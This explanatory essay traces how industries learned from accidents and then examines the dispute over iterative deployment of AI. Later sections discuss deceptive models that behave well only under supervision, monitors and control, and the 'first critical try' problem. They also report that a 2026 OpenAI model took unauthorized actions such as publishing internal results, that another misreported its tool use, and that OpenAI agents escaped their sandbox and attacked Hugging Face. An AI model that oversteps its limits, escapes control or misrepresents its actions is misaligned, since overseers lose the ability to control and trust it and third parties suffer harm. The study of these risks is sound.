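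Even in this system, regulators sometimes fail to act in time on what they learn. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software responding to one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed its nose down. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia.

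In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The safety board found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since late 2021, including 85 that were extremely close. These records contained the right warning signs, but officials had not moved the helicopter route.

### Do organizations learn from their failures?

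Three statistical studies tried to measure this kind of learning. Haunschild and Sullivan followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997, through 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents. They wanted to know whether airlines learn more when their accidents have varied causes. They sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance, and measured variety with the formula

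−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An airline with only one kind of cause scores 0, and one with four equally common kinds scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The researchers added up three years of scores for each airline, giving older years less weight.

Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes had lower rates of them afterward. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.1. The number of past events mattered much less, as each additional one was associated with a reduction of only about 0.04.

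Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied accidents make it harder to blame the pilot and stop looking for other causes. One airline executive told them about two accidents in the same year. In one, a pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics had forgotten to replace covers on the engines. The airline found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying because it emphasized leaving on time so much. However, variety mainly helped airlines with few types of aircraft. Those with mixed fleets seemed to learn from the industry's experience instead.

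Haunschild and Sullivan's study provides little evidence about whether lessons from minor events transfer to fatal ones, because it counts the two together. Fatal accidents were too rare to analyze separately, so they relied on earlier research suggesting that both kinds have the same causes, but a study of transfer would need to test that assumption.

In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was close to its target, the railroad learned mostly from its own experience. When the rate was far above or below the target, it learned more from other railroads. In *My Accident or Yours?*, a later analysis of the same industry and period, Dahlin and Baum (2025) found that railroads learned more from others' accidents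 than from their own, and that these lessons reached them through outside investigators' recommendations and regulation. This supports giving the job of learning to someone other than the company that had the accident, as Congress did for steamboats in 1852.

Madsen, who also did the study of coal mines, and Desai analyzed more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that organizations with past failures were less likely to fail later. After one year, they kept 89 percent of what they learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they learned from a success. If those rates continued, after five years they would keep 56 percent of what they learned from a failure and less than 1 percent of what they learned from a success.

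Madsen and Desai also found that launch organizations learned little from near misses. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but returned safely. NASA treated the flight as a success and investigated very little. A few months later, foam also came off Columbia's fuel tank and damaged its wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. The investigation of that accident led to 29 recommended changes.

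A methodological problem weakens these findings. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common statistical method can produce apparent evidence of learning from random data. The method predicts each outcome from the numbers of past successes and failures. Suppose every attempt has a 1 percent chance of failing, whatever happened before. Between one failure and the next, the count of past successes rises while the count of past failures stays the same, and the stretch always ends with a failure. The method therefore tends to link more successes with a higher risk of failure and, to offset this, more failures with a lower risk, which looks like learning from failure.

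When the researchers applied the method to American liver transplants, it seemed to show strong learning from patients' deaths, but it showed about twice as much when they replaced the real deaths with random ones. In a better test, they looked at the next operation after a patient had died within a day and found that the next patient's risk of dying was, if anything, higher.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* names all three studies as using similar methods but does not claim to refute them. Madsen and Desai's study is the most vulnerable to its criticism because it used cumulative counts of both successes and failures. Haunschild and Sullivan's main result is probably less vulnerable, since it concerns the variety of causes and uses only the previous three years. The studies are fairly good evidence that outside investigators help, but weak evidence about how much companies learn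 alone. On transfer, they mostly suggest that organizations neglect small failures.

### The dispute over trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky developed his argument that banning unproven trials also prevents the learning that would make them safe. He distinguished anticipation, preventing a danger before it occurs, from resilience, recovering from whatever happens. Jogging, one of his examples, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the week, so someone who avoided the first risk would lose the larger benefit. He thought anticipation made sense when people knew what to guard against and could do so without creating new dangers, conditions he believed were uncommon.

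This is a good argument against demanding proof before any trial, but a much weaker one against limiting the size of the first trials, because a small trial can supply the same information with less harm. The argument also depends on someone surviving to use the information. This is why Bostrom, in a 2002 paper, rejected trial and error for existential risks and called instead for foresight and a willingness to take preventive action and accept the sacrifices it requires.

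Foresight can fail too. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that it couldn't ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954, other physicists expected an American hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy, and it released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout harmed people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If the 1945 calculation had contained a similar error, there might have been nobody left to correct it.

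The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that either foresight or experience could make some technologies safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in more ways than operators can foresee and where faults spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. Extra safety devices can make these systems more dangerous by adding interactions. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and restricting recombinant DNA research.

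Three Mile Island was Charles Perrow's leading example of an unavoidable accident, but it fits his theory imperfectly, since an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant had already revealed the interaction that confused the operators. Researchers who study "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carrier crews, argue that training, backups and constant attention to small errors can prevent serious accidents. Cooke suggests combining the two views by treating small incidents as unavoidable and using them to prevent large ones. That seems sensible where the small incidents are precursors of large ones, but it gives no reason to think people will find every dangerous interaction in time.

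In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British philosopher of technology David Collingridge wrote that people often understand a technology's effects only once a good deal depends on it. To keep mistakes correctable, he recommended preferring technologies whose errors show up quickly and cost little to fix. A reactor that takes ten years to build and runs for forty does badly by this standard, because a company may have ordered dozens more before faults appear in the first one.

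Morone and Woodhouse studied how American regulators had handled risks too large to learn about by disaster, and found a common set of strategies. Two of their main cases are reactors and recombinant DNA. Regulators required protection against the worst outcome from the start and made it stricter than they thought necessary. They then tested the most important uncertainties, learned from smaller errors, and relaxed or tightened the rules as they found out more. This approach keeps Wildavsky's trials but makes errors less harmful. It answers Bostrom only if the protection prevents the final failure.

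### Reactor containment

The first protection against reactor accidents was distance. In 1950, advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission suggested keeping the public at least *R* miles from a reactor producing *P* kilowatts of heat, where

*R* = 0.01√*P*

A research reactor of 10,000 kilowatts needed an exclusion zone with a radius of one mile. A large modern power reactor of 3 million kilowatts would need a radius of about 17 miles, which would have ruled out many sites near the cities that would use the electricity. Designers therefore began to enclose reactors in strong, airtight containment buildings. These can hold in radioactive material from many kinds of accident, so designers do not need to predict exactly what will go wrong.

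Three Mile Island showed how valuable this was. The containment's designers had planned for a large pipe break, and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not become a significant problem for weeks after one. The accident instead began with a small leak and, within ten hours, produced enough hydrogen to burn or explode. Pressure in the building jumped by 28 pounds per square inch, and the building held. The President's Commission found that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 22 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling system, the containment water and tanks in a neighboring building. Containment was only part of the reason, because much of the iodine had dissolved in water. Between 2.4 million and 13 million curies of less harmful gases escaped.

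Larger reactors produced so much heat that, by the mid-1960s, government advisers doubted whether any containment building would survive a complete meltdown. Regulators responded by requiring better emergency cooling, which made safety depend more on pumps, valves and operators. Even when containment protected the public, the owner still faced a bill of at least $1 billion.

Later accidents showed the limits of the approach. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable containment building. At Fukushima in 2011, three Japanese reactors melted down after a tsunami cut off their power, and their containments leaked. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

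### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the estimated risk.

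The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed rules in 1976. It set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. For riskier work, it also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. It banned a few experiments.

To test the danger directly, researchers in a high-security laboratory then put DNA from a virus that readily infects mice into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice that swallowed them did not become infected. Other specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a cause of epidemics. Scientists also found that some gene combinations they had feared already occurred in nature. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules starting in 1979, and within a few years had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest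 containment levels.

Several circumstances made this caution workable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most depended on government grants that the NIH could withdraw. Companies had not yet invested much, so few people stood to lose money from a delay. Most importantly, researchers could study the danger on a small scale behind barriers, and the NIH could loosen the rules one step at a time. Reactor regulators had only some of these advantages. They could test pipes and pumps, but they couldn't melt down a full-sized reactor to see whether its containment would hold.

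The precautions delayed research on tumor viruses, and the weakened bacteria were hard to grow. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a British military laboratory for strict enough containment. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the team's samples. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later considered the episode an overreaction.

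No recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic, but this doesn't show that the rules prevented one, because the tests suggest that the danger was always small. Scientists did not know that in 1974. The rules gave them time to find out, but delayed some experiments by a few years.

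## The dispute over iterative deployment of AI

Biologists resumed work on recombinant DNA in small steps, behind barriers, and loosened the rules as they learned more. AI developers also proceed in steps, but do much of their learning after release, when millions of people are using a system. OpenAI has defended this policy of iterative deployment in detail. Much of the dispute over it concerns alignment (getting an AI system to do what people want) and what would happen if developers failed to align a system powerful enough to escape human control.

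### OpenAI's argument

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI explained how it planned to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It would deploy weaker systems first, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". People and governments would then have time to see what the systems did and make rules while the stakes were fairly low. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so OpenAI doubted that anyone could plan everything beforehand.

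OpenAI said it would act as if the risks were existential, and would significantly change this plan if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. It expected that even a transition that started slowly would move quickly in its final stages, because AGI might speed up its own development. Developers would then have the least time to learn when mistakes were most dangerous.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) put more weight on continuity in AI progress. OpenAI said it had once pictured AGI as a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. If that were right, current systems would reveal little about the one that mattered, and developers could only practice by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI now expected a series of steadily more useful systems, and concluded that the way to make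 the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

The argument for iterative deployment assumes that lessons from present versions apply to later ones. OpenAI accepts this only in part. It warns against assuming "alignment by default" and calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that some systems should not be released to the general public, but they disagree about whether a developer who learns by releasing systems would recognize such a system in time.

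### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model because it feared misuse. It let a few news outlets try a demonstration, then released a partial version and, some months later, the full model. The feared misuse did not follow. In 2025, OpenAI cited the episode as an example of its older, more cautious approach, which it said makes sense only if AI progress comes in sudden jumps.

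Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected to this account. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden jumps. He worried that the new account would create a burden of proof under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

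The sequence of releases supports Brundage. A developer who releases part of a system, watches what happens and then releases the rest is practicing a careful form of iterative deployment. As with recombinant DNA, the harmless outcome doesn't show that the care was a mistake, because nobody could have known the outcome beforehand. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues similarly in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that GPT-2's staged release let OpenAI test whether the model was dangerous while it could still turn the model off.

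### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a separate case for gradual adaptation. They argue that better AI changes society only after companies build products with it, people choose to use them, and organizations rearrange their work. These steps took decades for electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same for AI even if its abilities improve very fast.

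Learning from deployment is slower when mistakes can cause serious harm, because each step has to be safe. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game harmed no one. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for improving the software. This took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as safety allowed.

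Narayanan and Kapoor also give an example of a fault that testing missed. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This helped in tests on old records but was useless for warning a doctor who had not yet noticed anything.

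Supporters of iterative deployment expect regulation to deal with companies that compete by cutting corners. They say such races ended in industries including steamboats, mining and aviation once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. The steamboat record fits this fairly well, since explosions fell sharply after the 1852 Act. Mining fits less well. American miners waited more than sixty years after the Monongah disaster for a federal law with serious penalties, and tens of thousands of them died in that time. Society could recover from that delay, but it is doubtful whether it could recover from a similar delay in regulating the most powerful AI systems.

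In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor summarize their view as the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when developers build it. They think the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. A system that could cause serious harm while its developer was still testing it would also count against their view.

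*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) raises a different objection, that gradual effects may not stay gradual. This seems right, because a fast-rising curve can look much like a slow one early on. Slow adoption also offers little protection against deliberate misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to reorganize around AI.

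Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. They want governments to help hospitals, schools and power grids find their software flaws, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They doubt that restricting releases would achieve much, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. But they acknowledge that a few months can be valuable if defenders use them. Resilience can prevent some failures from becoming irrecoverable, but it doesn't help after a failure that is irrecoverable despite it. The case for relying on resilience therefore depends on how likely such failures are.

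### Continuous progress can still be fast

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about AI much smarter than humans, published a reply to OpenAI by one of its researchers. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the trend that past data would predict, and that trend can be very steep. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ more from today's world than today's differs from that of the 1500s, which does not suggest slow progress.

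MIRI's response reads OpenAI as predicting that centuries of change will happen in a few years, but OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years. The objection doesn't depend on the stronger reading. Suppose it takes 18 months to notice a fault, understand it and agree on a remedy. If AI capability doubles every five years, the newest systems will by then be about 1.2 times as capable as the one in which the fault appeared. If it doubles every six months, they will be 8 times as capable, so even though progress was smooth, the remedy will have been designed for a much less capable system.

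Eighteen months would be fast by historical standards. A House committee knew the dangers of low water in steamboat boilers about twenty years before the pump that solved the problem at landings became common. Software developers can distribute a fix much faster, because they can change every copy of a program in a day. But they may not be much faster at working out what went wrong or at getting competitors and governments to agree.

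Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems often, with minor changes each time. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would be that small. Mowshowitz thinks that several past models brought sudden changes in what AI could do, and that the most important changes are still to come. He expects some safety methods to stop working at about the time their failure becomes much more dangerous, because greater capability causes both.

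Mowshowitz still supports iterative deployment for current systems, with proper precautions, provided that developers also use it "to figure out when to stop". He distinguishes closed deployment, in which the developer keeps control of the model, from open deployment, in which anyone can download it. A developer can withdraw a closed model after finding a fault but can't recall downloaded copies. Developers can therefore recover from more failures under closed deployment, though it would not help against a system that could prevent its own withdrawal.

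MIRI's response also argues that OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof. In MIRI's view, a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction, and doesn't know how to control it, should have to show that the product won't do so. This is close to the demand for a guarantee against error that Wildavsky rejected in 1979. He had a good reason to reject it for steam engines, since a society can survive a bad engine and build a better one, but that reason is much weaker for a technology whose failure society might not survive.

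But no developer could meet the demand in its strictest form, because no amount of successful testing proves that a failure will never happen. A more workable demand is for the developer to show, with evidence that outsiders can check, that the risk is low enough for the benefits to justify it. OpenAI's 2023 plan went some way toward this by calling for independent audits before new systems are released.

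### Faults that nobody notices

Developers can't fix a fault they don't see. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) accepts that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong works well in most fields. He argues that if it also works for AI, humanity will probably survive, so researchers who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. Two such cases were already familiar, a sudden jump in capability and a system that behaves well to deceive its developers, and Wentworth adds simpler ones.

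Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers fix some errors, but they also learn to write programs that fail without showing a message. He thinks developers do something similar with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people rate an AI system's answers and highly rated behavior becomes more likely. The training removes the faults raters notice but leaves, or even rewards, the ones they overlook.

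This could mislead a developer into overestimating how much training has improved a system. Suppose a system has 100 obvious faults, which raters notice 90 percent of the time, and 100 subtle ones, which they notice 10 percent of the time. The raters find 100 faults in the first check, and training removes them all. The system now has 10 obvious faults and 90 subtle ones. If the same percentages hold in the next check, the raters will find 18. The number of faults they find has fallen by 82 percent, but the number in the system has fallen by only half.

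In another of Wentworth's examples, people don't know what problem to look for. Someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, which works perfectly, and shares the plans online. Nobody has asked whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and normal use would not raise the question until someone built one. His historical example is leaded gasoline, whose harm became visible only after decades of large-scale use. DDT followed much the same pattern.

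Wentworth considers the objection that companies hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that humanity was hard to wipe out with twentieth-century technology. A large company's hidden fault could kill people at one refinery, as at Texas City, but an equally well hidden fault in a much more powerful system could do far more damage.

Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, agrees that this kind of iteration would probably fail but denies that anyone can know it will. He imagines developers who have a fairly capable AI system roughly under control and try to make it fully corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it and shut it down. They have excellent security, specialists who examine the system's internal workings, and tests designed to look as if nobody is watching. He combines rough guesses about three ways the effort could fail.

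| Way to fail | Chance that it ruins the attempt | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | 25% | 75% |
| Deception or hidden problems | 50% | 50% |
| Confusion about what to aim for | 70% | 30% |

Multiplying the last column gives about an 11 percent chance of success, assuming the three dangers are independent. If the same circumstances tended to cause all three, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. Harms offers the numbers as thinking out loud, and they are useful mainly for showing that someone can reject the claim that iteration is doomed and still consider it reckless.

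Wentworth objected in the comments that training rewards only a system's output, not how the system produces it. A system could therefore learn to write convincing reports of searching itself for faults without doing the search. Harms compared this to testing a student in algebra. One right answer might be luck or cheating, but a student who solves harder problems with no way to cheat, and can explain the principles, very likely understands algebra. Wentworth replied that people who measure something easy in place of something hard are usually wrong about how the two are related.

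Wentworth's warning has historical support, because French engineers relied for twenty years on the absence of detectable gas, which was evidence about the wrong danger. But his conclusion that people should mostly ignore such indirect evidence goes too far. DeHaven's injury reports were also indirect, and they correctly showed that car doors needed stronger locks. Indirect measurements work when someone has checked them against what they are supposed to measure. Developers can do this for some AI faults by planting a known fault in a system and seeing whether their tests find it. A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one, so success would be encouraging but not conclusive.

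### The first critical try

The phrase "first critical try" comes from a list of reasons for pessimism that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published in 2022. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* highlights two of its points. The first is that developers must get alignment right the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if misaligned, because nobody would be left to try again if they failed. The second is that alignment achieved in safe conditions must carry over to dangerous ones. The first point contradicts the recovery premise for such systems, and the second is a reason to doubt transfer.

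Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, restates the argument as it applies to artificial superintelligence (ASI), using examples from engineering and war. One is NASA's *Mars Observer* probe, which cost $813 million and drew on experience with earlier probes, tests on Earth and well-understood physics. NASA lost contact with the probe eleven months into its flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth had not reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

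NASA could send software corrections by radio to an earlier Mars lander, *Viking 1*. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to help its aging battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. This is probably Yudkowsky's most useful example for judging iterative deployment, because it shows that a plan to fix problems later depends on a mechanism that can fail. The counterpart in AI would be a system that interfered with the people or software monitoring it.

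Several researchers had replied to the 2022 version, and commenters on the 2026 essay quoted their replies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote that people would be able to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" before any critical try. Sam Marks, another researcher, suggested that AI systems may begin to deceive people before becoming good at it, which would give developers some chances to respond.

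Yudkowsky says he never denied that developers can learn from earlier systems, and he acknowledged in his 2022 list that they could gather information from weaker ones. One defender wrote in the comments that the question is whether they will learn enough. Both sides can be right about their main point. Suppose the first critical try would have a 50 percent chance of failing without any earlier lessons. The risk falls to 5 percent if lessons from weaker systems prevent nine in ten of those failures, but only to 45 percent if they prevent one in ten. There is only one try in both cases, and we can't determine from the phrase or the space probes which case is closer to the truth.

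The examples also make a single try look more hopeless than it is. France had one chance to stop the German invasion of 1940, another of Yudkowsky's cases, but the German attack was also a one-time gamble, and it succeeded. NASA has lost Mars probes, but it has also landed them. Yudkowsky would answer that engineers who succeed the first time choose problems they understand, and that nobody understands the inside of an AI system as well as NASA understood valves. His argument depends more on that claim about present knowledge than on the lack of a second try.

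Marks's suggestion is promising because clumsy deception would be a precursor in the strict sense. It would share a cause with successful deception, much as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse shared one with the accident at Three Mile Island. But if developers respond and deception becomes rarer in their tests, they may have removed its cause, or the systems may have become better at avoiding detection. Nuclear engineers never had to consider that second possibility with valves.

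Developers might avoid some critical tries altogether. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that society should make the rest of the world strong enough that no AI system could take over alone. He thinks that if people still used such systems throughout the economy, it would be harder to avoid situations in which many of them could take over together. Yudkowsky objects that a plan to have AI systems restrain one another must also work the first time, and that the systems might gain more by cooperating against people.

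Passing one critical try would not end the danger either. A reader pointed out that later systems would bring further tries, and that humanity would have a chance of never failing only if the risk on the *n*th try shrank faster than 1/*n*. This is nearly the same condition as requiring *b* to be greater than 1 in the hazard model.

### Aircraft faults and anticipated punishment

*AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), by the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, defends learning from problems as they arise. It criticizes AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development once systems are highly capable and use them to research alignment. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, where he says engineers have no grand theory of why airplanes crash. When they find metal fatigue in an engine, they require inspections and move on to the next fault. They also test planes and build in backups before anything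 goes wrong. Decker argues that if someone invented flying saucers, engineers would make them safe by the same methods, but could not usefully start before the saucers existed.

Decker expects alignment by default because developers already train AI to do what they want. He sees no basic difference between training a system to write working code and training it not to kill people. He thinks AI systems could monitor one another, and that people would not need to understand their inner workings, just as programmers don't need to read machine code. A pause, he thinks, would let less careful companies catch up with the current leaders. He mainly fears that people will direct AI to do terrible things.

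Some of Decker's criticism does not apply to the proposed pause. As one of his readers pointed out, researchers would already have very capable systems to study when the pause began, so they would not be theorizing about machines that don't exist. The pause would also apply to every company, although Decker has reason to doubt that governments could enforce it. His aircraft comparison matters more to the wider dispute because it is a claim about what kind of faults AI systems have.

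Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of an earlier AI forecast, answered with a story in which Decker falls into Hell and is enslaved by slow-witted demons. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give the copies superhuman strength. When he asks how they will prevent a revolt, they reply that beatings have always worked and that they will deal with new problems as they appear. Alexander challenges anyone with such a plan to ask whether it would work on them.

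A system that can anticipate correction may behave well because correction has changed its aims, or only because it is still weak enough for people to correct. Its behavior looks the same in both cases until it becomes too strong to correct. Airplanes don't pose this problem, because metal fatigue doesn't depend on whether an inspector is watching. Alexander compares correcting such a system to punishing a child for stealing cookies. The child may come to accept that stealing is wrong, or may simply learn not to get caught. He thinks training could produce either result, and that AI belongs somewhere between airplanes and people.

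The story assumes part of its conclusion. Decker arrives in Hell already wanting his freedom, and the demons' training never changes that wish. Developers shape an AI system's aims from the beginning, so it may have no hidden wish for training to suppress. Alexander replies that nobody knows in detail what training changes inside a system. This uncertainty is reason enough to reject Decker's confidence that alignment will happen by default, but it doesn't show that training usually fails.

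Decker's view would gain support if faults that developers corrected in one system stayed corrected in much more capable ones, if new faults looked like random errors, and if systems behaved the same whether or not there were signs of a test. Alexander's view would gain support if corrected faults returned wherever detection was unlikely, or if more capable systems hid their misbehavior more often. Good behavior under obvious supervision does not favor either view, because both predict it.

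Suppose one system has learned to behave well and does so in 99 percent of tests, whether or not they show signs of supervision. Another has only learned not to get caught, and behaves well in 99 percent of tests that show signs of supervision but 80 percent of those that don't. Twenty good results in a row are equally likely from either system when the tests show signs of supervision, but about 70 times as likely from the first when they don't (0.99²⁰ ÷ 0.80²⁰ ≈ 71).

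Such tests are worth running, but they become less informative if a system gets better at recognizing them. They also can't safely include the situation that matters most to Alexander's argument, in which the system really could prevent people from correcting it.

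## What deployment had revealed about AI by late 2026

By late 2026, AI companies had a deployment record to check these arguments against. OpenAI supplied much of the detailed evidence. A company that reports its failures can look worse than one that stays silent, so the record is a poor guide to which developer is most careful.

### A fault that tests had missed

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its employees a new model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and it sometimes did things nobody had authorized, such as publishing a result it should have shared only inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's existing tests had not caught these failures.

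OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long runs, and that training the model to retain them kept it well behaved for longer. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of a model's actions and can pause the work and alert the user, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases of misbehavior. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier ones had, and the company judged that the ones they missed were minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

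Correction worked here much as its supporters describe, and it took months at most, whereas steamboat engineers needed decades. But the evidence that the fault was fixed is weaker than the evidence that it existed. OpenAI already knew about the cases it replayed, and a few weeks is a short time to look for a rare failure.

The model's unauthorized post, an entry in a public contest, also shows that even a small mistake can be permanent. OpenAI withdrew the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The entry did no obvious harm, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

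### Forecasting behavior from old conversations

OpenAI also uses past deployments to test new models before release. It takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, deletes the model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as lying to the user about tools. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will behave badly after release, and can then compare the forecast with real conversations.

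OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results from about 1.3 million conversations across several releases. The median forecast of how often a behavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were far larger. The worst for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The full paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

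The method did well at predicting whether behaviors would become more or less common. Among those whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses. Averaged over all 20 behaviors, however, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. This is a limited weakness, because many of the rates had hardly changed. Developers most need forecasts for behaviors whose rates change substantially, and simulation gave the better estimate for 8 of the 11 that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

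Simulated conversations also help evaluate systems that behave well only when they recognize a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 which conversations were tests, it flagged 5.4 percent of the real ones, 5.1 percent of the simulated ones and almost all of the traditional tests. Sessions with agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, are harder to simulate because the test has to imitate files, websites and programs. In OpenAI's first attempts, simulated sessions fooled an AI judge only 11.6 percent of the time. Better imitations raised this to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

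Simulation cannot measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which is its main weakness for severe failures. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, behavior just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. The rule of three sets the same kind of limit on any record without failures. OpenAI therefore still relies on people and programs that deliberately try to provoke rare failures. Simulation mostly improves forecasts of common faults, which developers would have discovered soon after release anyway.

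### Danger before release

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Yet people arguing over iterative deployment have mostly assumed that the danger to the public begins when a company releases a system, so a cautious company can protect people by waiting.

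Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents left their isolated environment and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test their abilities fully, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). A promise never to release a dangerous model would therefore not have prevented the attack.

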